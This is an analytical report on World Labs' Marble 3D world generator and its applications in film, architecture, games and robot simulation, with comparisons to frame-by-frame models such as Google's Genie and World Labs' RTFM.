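Rubloff's *Marble x Nuke Loads World Labs Marble Splats* describes a free tool by Patrick Crucke for Nuke, a program that combines filmed and digital images. Filmmakers who would rather stay in Nuke can use the tool to generate Marble worlds from text or pictures and load them into Nuke's 3D view, so they don't have to download and import the files themselves.

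Artists can still have much to do after Marble generates a world, as they did for the television series *Harlan Coben's Final Twist*. The production company Promise recreated ten historic crime scenes that had since changed or disappeared. According to World Labs' *From Archive to Production* (2026), the team often had only a handful of old photographs, some of them dark, blurry or all from one viewpoint. The production team restored the photographs with AI and gave them to Marble. Artists then extended the missing parts, refined the geometry, replaced weak textures and corrected inconsistencies. Coben, the host, performed in front of a large LED screen that showed the finished location and responded to the camera's movement.

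World Labs says this let artists start refining much earlier, but gives no figure for the time or money saved. It also says the locations stayed faithful to the originals, which is hard to accept without qualification because the artists who corrected made-up details in Marble's output had only the same few photographs to work from. In a series about real crimes, viewers could easily mistake an invented corner of a room for a documented one.

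### Rooms for architects and their clients

Interior AI is a real version of the interior-design app in the earlier examples. A homeowner photographs a living room, chooses a new style and walks through the redesigned room. World Labs' *Reframing Space* (2025) calls it the first consumer app to integrate the company's world model. The World API has no function for restyling a photo, so Interior AI presumably redraws the picture before Marble turns it into a 3D room.

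Fenestra, a tool for professionals, places sketches, videos and Marble worlds side by side on a large canvas, and a designer can enter a world without opening another program. Designers can start from a sketch, a board of material samples or a 3D model. The World API doesn't accept 3D models, so Fenestra probably sends a picture of the model instead. Marble would then have to estimate distances that the original model contained. Those estimates may be fine for judging light and atmosphere, but designers should take any measurements from the original model.

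xFigura offers something similar in a node-based tool, where users connect the steps of a design as boxes in a diagram. Harvey (2026), in *World Models Just Got Their GPT-2 Moment*, writes that it turns sketches into walkable spaces for client presentations, though his short article adds little to World Labs' own announcement.

SHoP Architects is the best-known architecture firm in World Labs' publicity, but its endorsement is weaker than it looks because neither published version describes a project in which the firm used Marble. In November 2025, World Labs quoted Nikos Michelis, an associate at SHoP, who predicted that the technology would narrow the communication gap between designers and clients and said he was "looking forward to integrating" it into current workflows. World Labs repeated the prediction under the firm's name in its World API launch post, but left out the part about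 future integration.

World Labs also says that Fenestra's integration cuts the time between concept and visualisation from hours or days to minutes. That is plausible, but the company doesn't report timing any real project. The larger risk is that a client could mistake a window that Marble invented for part of the design and approve it. UploadVR's *Marble Turns An Image Into A WebXR Volumetric Scene In Minutes*, an outside review, praises the speed but gives a similar warning about anything beyond the frame of a single photo.

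### Adding rules and players

Marble's worlds have no goals, scores or opponents. Rosebud, a service for making browser games, adds them. Its *From World Generation to Multiplayer* describes a demonstration game based on Simon Says, in which players obey only the commands that begin with "Simon says".

The team generated several scenes in the Marble app and joined them with its Composer tool. It then exported a collider mesh of the whole place and imported it into Rosebud. There, an AI assistant called Rosie added player movement, the events players trigger and visual effects. Rosebud still listed a direct connection to Marble as future work, so this was not a World API integration.

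The World API has no equivalent of Composer, which may be one reason game makers favour the app. Games often need many connected places, and developers who request them one at a time through the API have to join them elsewhere.

### How three people made *ICARE*

*ICARE* is a browser game about Icarus, who in Greek myth flew too close to the sun. Players explore a series of dream landscapes and return lost tools to figures such as Leonardo da Vinci, Nikola Tesla and Frida Kahlo. The studio WithLore made it with World Labs in about two months. World Labs' *How WithLore Built ICARE* (2026) credits Loic Picon for art and animation, Nicholas Hildebrandt for environments and interface design, and Sunz Kim for technical art direction and engineering.

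WithLore's team used Marble to generate environments, so they could walk around a landscape immediately and replace it if it didn't work. Game studios often paint concept art first and build the environment later, and may discover only then that it feels cramped or dull.

For the rest of the game, the team wrote its own software on top of Three.js to run the characters, props, effects and interface. It also used ordinary 3D graphics for terrain, probably in part because splats don't provide a solid surface. The team generated voices with ElevenLabs and music with Suno, and used the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code for some of the programming.

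Spark streams the landscapes into the browser in pieces. WithLore also connected the animation program Blender to the running game, so the team could animate the launch video in the game's own scenes without rebuilding them elsewhere.

WithLore estimates that a project of this size would have taken closer to a year with its previous methods. If so, the team worked about six times as fast. That speedup can't all be attributed to Marble, because the team also used AI for code, voices and music. The one-year figure is also a guess, since the studio never made the game with its previous methods. Anyone can play *ICARE* and judge the result, but World Labs doesn't report how many worlds the team generated, how many it discarded, or how long it spent cleaning up the rest.

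### Where the time goes

James C. Kane, who also built *Starspeed*, is more open about the cleanup. He made *The Shadow of the Czar*, a black-and-white detective game, in six weeks in 2025. World Labs' *The Shadow of the Czar* (2025) explains that he started with stills from old public-domain films, used an image model to remove the actors, and generated many test worlds from the edited stills. He then stitched the best alleys and shopfronts into one neighbourhood.

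Kane says in an XR AI Spotlight interview, *Tools and Workflows for Shipping Web Games*, that Marble returned each scene in three or four minutes. He calls editing the splats "the worst part". He found it hard to cut a straight edge or to select one object without also selecting whatever was behind it, and he couldn't paint over mistakes. His friend Noah Ilbery helped clean up the joins.

The finished exterior was about half a kilometre across, too much for a browser to draw at once. Kane divided it into eight zones that load and unload as the player moves. He also wrote the script, voiced every character, filmed live actors, mixed the sound and programmed the system that runs the story.

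Kane told World Labs that Marble "lets one person do what used to take an entire team". This is slightly exaggerated, since Ilbery and a graphic designer, James Walker, helped him. Still, six weeks is very quick for a game with this much in it. Kane made the game in partnership with World Labs, so neither account is fully independent, but his complaints about editing are credible because they reflect badly on the company.

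### How many people use these products?

World Labs' *Marble Labs* page lists 17 case studies, ranging from zombie films to therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They are good evidence that people have found uses for Marble, but much weaker evidence of how often it disappoints, since a company has little reason to publish projects that customers abandoned.

OpenArt is the only one of these firms with a usage figure. World Labs' *OpenArt Worlds* (2026) reports that OpenArt users were making thousands of worlds a week by May 2026 and returning to old ones to capture more shots. At the API's July list price for Marble 1.1, 5,000 worlds a week would cost $6,320 a week, or about $330,000 a year. That is real use, but small for a company that has raised more than a billion dollars. World Labs also reports 7.3 million views of the launch on X and more than 12 million from influencer campaigns,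 which measure publicity rather than use.

OpenArt also offered its users less than the API allows. They could capture pictures from inside a world, but OpenArt left exporting splats and meshes to later versions.

### Objections from game workers, and the replies

Many people in the games industry don't want tools like this. GDC, a large annual conference for game developers, surveyed more than 2,300 professionals for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Some 52 per cent thought generative AI in general was having a negative effect on the industry, and only 7 per cent a positive one. Among visual and technical artists, whose work is closest to Marble's, 64 per cent thought the effect was negative. The negative figure for the whole industry was 30 per cent a year earlier, but the report cautions that changes to the survey make such comparisons difficult.

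Jobs are one reason, as more than a quarter of the respondents had been laid off in the previous two years. GDC doesn't blame AI for the layoffs, but they help explain why a claim that one person can replace a team would alarm people World Labs hopes to attract. In December 2025, six European video game unions said that employers were forcing AI tools on workers and making their conditions worse, according to the Financial Times' *AI ‘world models’ promise to reshape $190bn video games industry*.

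World Labs co-founder Justin Johnson says Marble supplies assets for existing ways of making games and isn't meant to overhaul them completely, according to All Global News, which restates a TechCrunch report. His co-founder Fei-Fei Li, however, told the Financial Times that game engines are "all up for disruption". Johnson's description fits the productions so far, since both WithLore and Kane had to build a game around what Marble generated, but it is less reassuring for the artists who would once have modelled the streets.

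Other supporters argue that the saved time will go into better games. Alexandre Moufarek of Google DeepMind, formerly of the games company Ubisoft, hopes that world models will give developers room to take risks and polish their work. An executive at a small studio said in the GDC survey that AI let the team achieve more than it otherwise could, according to Wccftech's *AI Is Theft, I Have to Use It Otherwise I'll Get Fired*. The argument is most convincing for studios like WithLore, which might never have hired a large art team, but a big publisher could just as easily keep the savings.

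A second objection concerns consent. Alexis Brutman, who runs the independent studio Astral Clocktower, says AI has no place in creative design, especially because developers have trained so many models on artists' work without permission. Brutman was responding to tools from Google and Roblox, in *Gamers and Devs Are Pushing Back Against AI in Game Development*, but the question of consent applies to Marble too. World Labs doesn't disclose what it trained the model on in its accounts of these productions. Kane used images from public-domain films as inputs, but that doesn't resolve the question of Marble's training data.

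John Carmack, the lead developer of *Quake II*, sees AI as the latest in a long line of power tools for programmers and artists. Push to Talk's *Can We Please Just Be Normal About AI* presents his view sympathetically. Its author has also written for a newsletter from Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in World Labs. Carmack's comparison is a reasonable reply to the claim that AI will make skilled people useless, but it doesn't address Brutman's objection, because power tools don't usually contain other people's work.

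Players' reactions may influence a studio's decision more than any of these arguments. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) describes PC gamers as stubbornly hostile to AI in games. Hiding the use of AI from them is risky, because World Labs' disclosure rule may require the studio to label the worlds as AI-generated.

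## Can generated worlds train and test robots?

Generated worlds can help train robots, mainly by giving them more varied surroundings to practise in. In one experiment, a pair of robot arms trained partly in varied Marble rooms with varied objects succeeded in 33 of 60 attempts in unfamiliar scenes. When trained on the same number of demonstrations, all of them real, they succeeded in 22. There is less evidence that generated worlds can test robots reliably. For either purpose, Marble supplies only the room, so the developer has to add everything the robot will pick up, open or push.

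### Why robots need so many rooms

Robots tend to fail when their surroundings change. In *WorldComposer*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained two small robot arms to set out tableware, open a microwave and fold cloth, using 50 real demonstrations of each task. They tried several policies, the programs that turn camera images into movements. With one common type, the arms succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts under the conditions they had trained in, 33 per cent in a new scene, and 15 per cent when both the scene and the objects were new.

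Practising in many real places would help robots, but it is slow. Each attempt occupies the robot and an operator, someone has to put everything back afterwards, and a mistake can break something. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), from the company Holiday Robotics, adds that real tests are hard to reproduce or run in parallel.

A simulator avoids most of these problems, but someone has to build the rooms it simulates. Abhishek Joshi, a contributor to the robot simulator RoboSuite, says in World Labs' *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) that a single high-quality environment can take weeks to prepare and check.

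Large collections of simulated rooms already exist. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) offers more than 230,000 indoor scenes and 48,000 objects that a robot can handle. Marble's main advantages over a ready-made collection are that its rooms look photographic and that it can start from a picture of the place where the robot will work.

### From a generated world to a simulation

A robot simulator has to calculate what happens and what the robot senses. *HolidayFactory 1.0* writes these as two functions, which in simplified form are:

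next state = F(current state, robot's action)

observation = O(current state)

Marble's splats affect only O, because they change only what the cameras see. The collider mesh adds solid surfaces to F, but these never move, so anything that can slide, swing or fall has to come from another source.

NVIDIA has published a guide to loading a Marble kitchen into Isaac Sim, its robot simulator:

1. Download the splats as a PLY file and the collider mesh as a GLB file.
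2. Convert the PLY file to USDZ, a format that Isaac Sim can read, with NVIDIA's 3DGRUT software. This requires Linux and an NVIDIA graphics processor.
3. Add a flat ground plane and move the splats until the kitchen floor lies on it.
4. Place a one-metre cube in the kitchen and resize the room until the cabinets and stove look right beside it. NVIDIA doubles the size of its example.
5. Import the collider mesh, rotate it to match the splats, turn on its physics and hide it.
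6. Add a robot and its controls, then drive it around to check that it stays on the floor and stops at the furniture.

Before the fifth step, the cube rests on the ground plane but passes straight through the kitchen's furniture.

A program that uses the World API gets some of this automatically:

| Part of the simulation | What the API supplies | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Splats | Conversion to the simulator's format |
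| Contact | Collider mesh | Alignment, physics settings and flat work surfaces |
| Scale | An approximate factor and a floor offset | A check against a known length |
| Movable objects | Nothing | Shapes, masses, friction and joints |
| Robot | Nothing | Body, sensors and controls |
| Task | Nothing | Starting positions and a rule for success |

Accurate scale matters more for training robots than for a virtual tour. If a real worktop is 90 centimetres high and the simulated one is 5 per cent too high, a robot that learns to reach for the simulated surface will reach 4.5 centimetres too high in the real room.

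Small bumps can also spoil a task. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes adding an invisible flat surface to a tabletop reconstructed by another system, because a marker pen could roll away on the slightly uneven mesh. Lu and colleagues flatten the work surfaces in their Marble scenes until the height varies by no more than a centimetre.

Another problem is the convex hull, the shape a sheet would make if stretched tightly around an object. *I2CD* (2026) reports that the simulator MuJoCo turns the meshes it loads into convex hulls, and that Isaac Sim's physics engine does so by default. The hull of a whole room is a solid block with the robot inside it. Isaac Sim offers other settings, but a MuJoCo user has to divide the room into convex pieces before loading it.

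### The first demonstrations

World Labs published two robotics case studies on November 12, 2025, two months before the public API. In *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble*, Joshi used a Marble kitchen in MuJoCo and RoboSuite. He remotely operated a robot arm to complete a long task with a pan, boxes, a microwave and a rubbish bin, all of which came from other software. He then rendered the recorded movements against the Marble splats in Blender.

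The other researcher, Hang Yin, worked in Isaac Sim. One four-legged robot found its way around a Marble house while another inspected the kitchen. In a Marble warehouse, an industrial arm stacked bins, but Yin had to add the arm, conveyor belt and boxes by hand. World Labs says Marble cut the time spent preparing environments by more than 90 per cent and improved the transfer of skills to real robots. The case study supports the first claim only with the researchers' estimate, and it doesn't support the second because it describes no test on a real robot.

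The second case study, World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025), covers the company's collaboration with Lightwheel, which makes simulated objects and tests for robots. Lightwheel uses Marble to generate a world from a single 360-degree picture of a real place, then adds its own objects, which have realistic physical properties. Robots then perform tasks in this world as part of RoboFinals, Lightwheel's evaluation platform.

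Lightwheel wants "digital cousins", places that resemble the original in structure but differ in detail, so the Marble room doesn't have to be an exact copy. This makes it much less of a problem that Marble tends to add things that weren't in the original, since the robot can treat an invented cupboard as one more obstacle.

World Labs says the process cuts the time needed to create an environment from weeks to minutes. The case study shows that the files work together, but World Labs doesn't report how many rooms Lightwheel made, how many were usable, or how well any robot performed in them, so it's unclear whether the tests are any good.

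### Do Marble worlds make robots better?

*WorldComposer* gives the most detailed answer. Most of its authors are at Peking University, but one works for Lightwheel, so the paper isn't fully independent of World Labs' partners. The team used Marble to copy each real scene from a panorama, then varied the room's style, furniture, textures and lighting. They also swapped in different objects from their own library.

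The team trained policies on 50 real demonstrations plus 50 runs of another kind, and tested them on real arms. Each figure below averages three tasks with 20 attempts each:

| Training data | Success in new scenes | Success with new objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real | 33% | 27% |
| 100 real | 37% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 in an exact copy | 33% | 35% |
| 50 real, 50 with random lighting and textures | 48% | 40% |
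| 50 real, 50 in varied scenes | 53% | 38% |
| 50 real, 50 with varied objects | 40% | 45% |
| 50 real, 50 with both kinds of variation | 55% | 48% |

An exact copy of the scene did not improve performance in new scenes, so the benefit seems to come from variety. Marble's varied scenes raised the success rate from 33 to 53 per cent, but most of the gain with new objects came from the team's own library.

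The advantage over random lighting and textures is much less certain. The difference, 33 successes against 29 in 60 attempts each, could easily be chance. The simpler method may be enough for some developers.

Increasing the number of scene variations from one to ten, with the total still at 100 runs, raised success in new scenes from 40 to 62 per cent. Ten worlds made from panoramas would cost $12 at the API's July price, so they are a small part of the expense.

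The rest of the process is also fairly quick. Lu and colleagues estimate that each scene takes about 30 minutes to generate through a cloud API, probably the World API. They estimate that each simulated run takes 0.6 minutes to record on one graphics card, so 1,000 runs take ten hours. Performance in the hardest setting, where both the scene and the objects were new, kept rising as the team added simulated runs, up to 1,000.

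In *Worlds in One Demo*, Guo, Li and Shi (2026) work around the missing physics by making training videos without a physics simulation. At Carnegie Mellon University, they recorded a person operating a wheeled robot through a task once. Their software moves the recorded grasp to new positions in a Marble room, plans a route there that avoids obstacles, and draws the robot and objects in front of the splats. They then train the robot's policy on these composite videos, which all show a successful grasp because they reuse the recorded one.

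Marble made each new room from one photo. The team says such scenes often lack real-world scale, so an AI model estimates the height of the furniture and the software resizes the room to match.

The team tested four tasks in three real places that were absent from the original recording. A policy trained only on the original scene made almost no progress, while one also trained on the Marble rooms made substantial progress on all four tasks. However, the Marble rooms were made from photos of those same three places. The method would suit an owner who photographs a kitchen before the robot arrives, but the test doesn't show how well the robot would do in a kitchen it has no picture of.

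In the paper's main test, the robot averaged 54.8 per cent progress across five tasks, compared with zero after training on the single demonstration alone. This figure, the paper's best known, counts completed steps rather than completed tasks. On a second robot, the policy picked up a cola can in five of ten attempts and got it into the bin in three of those five. That counts as 40 per cent progress, although the robot completed the task in only 30 per cent of attempts.

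Much of the gain also came from deliberately disturbing the positions of the robot and objects during training, which doesn't involve Marble. When Guo and colleagues left out this step, average progress in the main test fell to 15.7 per cent. Their method can't model cloth or liquids, and people sometimes have to correct its mistakes.

### Does success in simulation predict success in reality?

A simulator can be useful for testing even if its success rates are wrong, as long as better policies score higher. Researchers often measure this with the Pearson correlation coefficient, r. If x is a policy's success rate in simulation and y its success rate in reality, then

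r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship. Take three made-up policies:

| Policy | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 20% |
| C | 80% | 60% |

The averages are 0.5 and 0.3. The top of the fraction is (−0.3 × −0.2) + (0 × −0.1) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.15, and the bottom is √(0.18 × 0.14) ≈ 0.159, so r is about 0.94. The correlation is high because the simulator ranks the policies correctly and roughly matches the gaps between them, even though it overstates policy B's success rate by 30 percentage points. A developer could use it to choose policy C, but couldn't rely on its estimate that C will work 80 per cent of the time.

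Lu and colleagues report a correlation (r) of 0.91 between simulated and real results for their Marble scenes. They compared four types of policy at four levels of novelty, averaging over the three tasks, so the correlation is calculated from 16 points. At every level, the four types ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, apart from one tie.

That is encouraging, but the team trained separate policies for the two settings. The policies tested in simulation learned from 100 simulated runs per task, and those tested on the real arms learned from 50 human demonstrations. The result therefore shows that the same types of policy do well in both settings, but not that the simulator can predict how a particular trained policy will behave on a real robot, which is what a developer usually wants to know. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body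 Interactions* (2025) tests this more directly by running the same policies, trained on real demonstrations, in both the simulator and reality. However, its simulator uses a phone scan of the workspace rather than a generated world.

Averaging the tasks also hides large errors in opposite directions. These are the *WorldComposer* results with new objects, averaged over the four types of policy:

| Task | Simulation | Reality |
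|---|---|---|
| Set out tableware | 42% | 58% |
| Open a microwave | 47% | 68% |
| Fold cloth | 41% | 16% |

The three tasks look about equally hard in simulation, but cloth is by far the hardest in reality. When both the scene and the cloth were new, two of the four types of policy never succeeded on the real arms, despite scoring 19 and 22 per cent in simulation. The mismatch probably comes more from the simulated cloth than from the Marble room. Even so, a developer who trusted the overall correlation would badly misjudge this task.

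The team also tested navigation by joining several Marble rooms to match a real set of rooms and running the same navigation program in both. The robot found its target in 12 of 20 simulated attempts and 10 of 20 real ones, and it took similar paths in both. Navigation depends mainly on the rooms' appearance and layout, which Marble supplies, so it makes sense that simulated and real results agree better here. The test covered only one set of rooms and 40 attempts.

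### SceniX and World Labs' own robot results

World Labs (2026) announced on July 21 that SceniX, a robotics and simulation company, was joining it, but didn't disclose the terms. SceniX had worked on simulating how objects respond when a robot touches them, which Marble doesn't do.

A week later, World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) presented early results from SceniX's real-to-sim-to-real system. The system turns a real task into a simulation, trains or tests a policy there, and returns the policy to a real robot. Its developers reconstruct the task from recordings of the robot, its sensors, the objects and some demonstrations. They then perform the same movements in both settings and compare the results.

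World Labs says it trained the policies entirely in simulation. Five of them each ran on a real robot for an hour without human intervention:

| Robot | Task |
|---|---|
| RB-Y1 | Route a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms |
| YAM | Route, plug in and unplug a cable |
| Flexiv | Pick up and place test tubes |
| xArm | Take marker pens from a pile one at a time |
| xArm | Take pencils from a dense pile one at a time |

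These are difficult tasks, especially those with cables, which bend in ways that are hard to simulate. World Labs doesn't say how many times each robot repeated its task in the hour. If attempts are independent, a robot that succeeds 95 per cent of the time has a 36 per cent chance of completing 20 in a row, and less than a 1 per cent chance of completing 100. The robots that ran for an unbroken hour could therefore be very reliable, or fairly good and somewhat lucky.

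World Labs tested whether simulation could predict real performance on a different task, in which a two-armed ALOHA robot passes a cube from one hand to the other. It ran each saved version of a policy 2,000 times in simulation and 100 times in reality. Half of the attempts used cube positions within the range covered in training, and half used positions outside it. World Labs says the simulator ranked the policies correctly and showed where they would fail. It presents the results in charts but doesn't state success rates or a correlation coefficient in the text.

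The real trials are too few to confirm a fine ranking. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error of its score over 50 real attempts is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points over 1,000 simulated attempts. Two versions that differ by five points could easily come out in the wrong order on the real robot. The test can show that the simulator separates good policies from bad ones, but not that it separates good ones from slightly better ones.

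We can't learn much about the World API from any of this. The post mentions environments generated by world models but doesn't name Marble or report how many environments World Labs used. It also describes the system as proprietary. A developer who requests a kitchen through the API gets splats and a collider, which don't simulate how a cable bends.

### Are the worlds "physically plausible"?

World Labs wrote in its launch post that the API enables rapid generation of "physically plausible environments" for robotics. That is a reasonable description of the environments' shape. A Marble kitchen normally has a floor to stand on, worktops at a sensible height and walls that the collider makes solid.

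A Marble scene is a misleading guide to how objects behave. Hu and colleagues note that scenes made of splats contain no information about mass, friction or which object is resting on which. A robot that bumps into a light wooden chair in a Marble kitchen stops as if the chair were bolted to the floor. It can't lift the kettle off the worktop or open the drawers. In November 2025, Yin and Joshi listed working doors and drawers among their plans for future experiments.

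Whether this matters depends on the robot's job:

| Job | Use of an unmodified Marble world |
|---|---|
| Move through a house | Good, once someone has checked the scale and collider |
| Recognise furniture | Good, as long as the splats stay sharp |
| Pick up a cup | A background only; the cup must come from elsewhere |
| Open a drawer | None until someone replaces the cabinet with a jointed one |
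| Fold cloth | A background only; the cloth needs its own simulation |

Other generators start with separate objects. *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) describes one, EmbodiedGen, in which a language model plans the objects and their positions from a task description, and the software builds an interactive scene from that plan. A developer whose robot has to handle most of what it sees would do better to start with EmbodiedGen or a collection such as *MolmoSpaces*, and use Marble for the surroundings that the robot never touches.

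## Why return a 3D scene instead of generating video frame by frame?

Marble generates a scene once. Any suitable program can then draw it from any angle, as often as the user likes, without another payment to World Labs. The main alternative is a frame-by-frame world model, which generates each video frame in response to the user's movement and stores no separate 3D scene. Such a model can show rain, animals and a ball rolling away, while everything in a Marble world stands still. But it costs far more to run, and most of its worlds last only a few minutes.

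### What happens when the user turns around

Someone using the interior-design app looks at the fireplace, turns to the sofa, and then turns back. With a Marble room, the app works like this:

1. The phone downloads the splats once.
2. When the user turns, the phone calculates the new camera direction.
3. The phone draws the same splats from that direction.

picture = draw(scene, camera)

The fireplace looks the same as before because nothing has changed the scene. With a frame-by-frame model, the steps are different:

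1. The phone sends the user's movement to a server.
2. The model takes the most recent pictures and the movement, and generates the next picture.
3. The server streams that picture to the phone, and the cycle repeats, typically more than 20 times a second.

next picture = model(recent pictures, user's action)

A model that generates video frame by frame does not store the scene. Suppose it can take in the last ten seconds of video, or 240 frames at 24 a second. If the user turns from a fireplace to look at a sofa for 15 seconds, none of those frames shows the fireplace any more, so the model has to make up a new one when the user turns back. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes the same fault in an ordinary generated video, in which a dog's collar disappears as the dog runs behind a love seat, and the love seat then becomes a sofa. A longer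 memory helps, but each new frame then takes more computation because the model has more frames to process.

| | World API | Frame-by-frame model |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The scene stays the same | Depends on the model's memory |
| Cost | Once per world | Every minute, for every user |
| Editing | Exact, but often laborious | Quick typed requests, with less control |
| Export | Splats and meshes | Video |
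| Moving objects | The developer adds them | The model generates them |
| Response to actions | The developer programs it | The model predicts it |

### Google's Genie models

Google DeepMind, which has the best-known frame-by-frame models, previewed Genie 3 in August 2025. According to the team's abstract for a NeurIPS talk, *Genie 3*, the model ran at 720p and 24 frames a second, stayed consistent for minutes, and could simulate water, lighting and natural ecosystems.

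Public sessions were much shorter at first. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026) describes a web app based on Genie 3 that opened to American subscribers of Google AI Ultra on January 29, eight days after the World API launch. Particle News' *Google DeepMind rolls out Project Genie to AI Ultra subscribers* reports that sessions were limited to 60 seconds, which DeepMind attributed to the cost of computing and the need to dedicate hardware to each session. Early testers also complained about slow controls and inconsistent physics.

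Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. It adds sound and lets users change a world while they are in it, for example by typing a request for snow. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* explains that the company's Gemini models help keep the simulation coherent. A session lasts about two minutes, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) reports longer, three-minute sessions for the older Genie 3, along with a way to chain worlds together.

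Genie 4 reached Ultra subscribers on November 18 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Google added it to the Gemini API the next day (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026), making it a direct alternative for developers.

凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that on a fast network Genie 4's picture responds to a key press in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and to a typed change in one to two seconds. The controls stutter if a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to travel to the server and back. Google serves the model only from data centres in the United States, so this could rule out many users in Asia. A phone can draw a downloaded Marble room without waiting for a server.

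Genie 4 also generates from a rolling window of recent frames and leaves no lasting 3D asset. Once a session ends, nobody can reopen it. This would be a serious drawback for the interior-design app, because customers couldn't return later to a room they liked.

### What a minute costs

A minute of Genie 4 costs about $6.05, according to 凤凰网. At the World API's July prices, generating a world from text with Marble 1.1 costs $1.264, about as much as 12.5 seconds of Genie 4.

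The gap widens when people share a world. If 100 customers each spend two minutes in the same virtual showroom, the bills are:

Genie 4: 100 × 2 × $6.05 = $1,210

World API: $1.264, plus the cost of delivering the files

The full-resolution splats for a single room are at most about 50 MB, so 100 downloads total at most about 5 GB. If every customer wants a different room, the World API bill rises to $126.40, still about a tenth of Genie's.

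Genie's price includes sound, movement and responses to the user's actions, while a developer who wants those in a Marble room has to build them. So Genie could be cheaper for someone who needs 30 seconds of a flooded street and would otherwise have to hire an animator.

The two approaches also differ in how many people they can serve at once. Google's highest listed tier allows ten Genie 4 sessions at a time, so if 60 customers arrive together and each stays for two minutes, the last ten wait ten minutes to start. They would wait even longer for the World API to generate 60 new rooms, because its limit on starts also creates a queue, but any number of people can visit a finished room together.

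### Odyssey and Runway

Odyssey sold frame-by-frame worlds to developers before Google did. It released an API for its model Odyssey-2 Pro within days of the World API, and Harvey covered the two launches together. Odyssey-2 Pro streams 720p video at 22 frames a second. A user can start with "a laughing baby", then type "a kitten appears" to change the video while it runs.

In January 2026, Odyssey-2 Pro could run for minutes, and Odyssey planned to extend this to hours and then days. The company called the launch a "GPT-2 moment", after an early language model that preceded ChatGPT. The comparison implies that the technology was promising but still immature.

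Runway, a company known for AI video, offers a family of models called GWM-1, with separate versions for explorable worlds, robotics and talking characters. *Coherent, Interactive Worlds* groups the explorable version with Genie 3 as video that users control in real time, and contrasts both with models that make exportable 3D spaces. It also puts RTFM, another World Labs model, in the video group.

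### World Labs built one as well

World Labs released RTFM (Real-Time Frame Model) on October 16, 2025, less than a month before Marble's general release. It was a research preview that people could try in a browser (World Labs, *RTFM*, 2025). The model takes one or more pictures of a place and generates views from new positions without building an explicit 3D scene. It learned from large amounts of video to reproduce effects such as shadows and reflections, which graphics programmers usually write rules for.

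Its most interesting feature is its memory. RTFM stores each frame with a pose, meaning the position and direction of the camera. To generate a new view, it works like this:

1. The software takes the pose the user has moved to.
2. It looks up stored frames with nearby poses, however long ago the model generated them.
3. The model generates the new view from those frames.
4. The software stores the new view with its own pose.

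If the user returns to the fireplace after an hour, the software retrieves the old pictures of the fireplace and leaves out those of the garden. This keeps the amount of material for each new frame manageable, and World Labs says users can explore forever without the model losing track of the world. A rolling window can't do this because it selects frames by age rather than by place.

RTFM's worlds don't change, though, and World Labs listed moving worlds and interaction as future work. Old images are a reliable guide to things that stay the same, such as a fireplace, but would be a poor guide to a fire that has since gone out. Genie 4's worlds change a lot but, unlike RTFM's, last only a short time.

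This kind of model needs a lot of computing power. World Labs estimated that a straightforward design would need more than 100,000 tokens (the small units of data such models process) a second for interactive 4K video at 60 frames a second. For the world to persist for an hour, the model would have to keep well over 100 million tokens in context. RTFM avoids some of this computation and runs on a single H100, a powerful Nvidia processor.

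Genie 4's prices suggest that the estimate was about right. Google charges $17.50 for a million tokens of video, so the $6.05 charged for a minute buys about 346,000 tokens, or 240 per frame. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as a 720p one, and 60 frames a second is 2.5 times as many as 24. If tokens increase in proportion, 4K video at 60 frames a second would need about 130,000 tokens a second and cost $136 a minute. Marble's splats can appear on a 4K screen at no extra charge, but they won't contain any more detail.

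### Who else returns 3D scenes?

Tencent's HY-World 2.0 is probably Marble's closest rival because it also turns pictures into splats and meshes. AMAP's ABot-3DWorld 0 makes splats too. Meta's WorldGen works from a picture or layout of a whole site.

Moonlake, another company, starts from game engines, which already have separate objects and rules for how they behave. In material accompanying the podcast *Moonlake*, the company's co-founder Fan-yun Sun and the AI researchers Chris Manning and Ian Goodfellow argue for structure and causality over "blind scaling". They point out that leading models still show solid objects floating in the air or passing through each other. They also doubt that planning an action often requires a high-resolution picture, since people with limited sight plan well.

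Moonlake's approach addresses a criticism of Marble that also largely applies to Marble's other 3D rivals. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* tested World Labs' cheapest model on one image and found "a weightless world" in which the visitor floats through things. A collider mesh would stop the visitor at the walls, but it wouldn't give a chair any weight.

### The argument of "3D as code"

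World Labs set out its case for explicit 3D in *3D as code* on March 3, 2026, six weeks after the World API launch. *3D as code* starts with an example about language models. If someone needs to sort a million numbers, it makes more sense to ask a chatbot for a sorting program than to paste in the numbers and ask for the sorted list, because a person can read the program, test it, save it and run it again.

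World Labs compares a frame-by-frame model to a chatbot that sorts a list itself, and Marble to a chatbot that writes a program to sort it. In this analogy, the 3D scene is the code, and a game engine or simulator is the computer that runs it. TechTalks had already drawn a similar contrast in 2025 between Marble, which produces exportable splats, and Genie 3, which generates and simulates a world in one model.

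World Labs says an interactive world needs a record of what exists, rules for how it changes, and a way to draw it. A game engine keeps these separate, while a frame-by-frame model combines them in one network. World Labs sees several problems with combining them.

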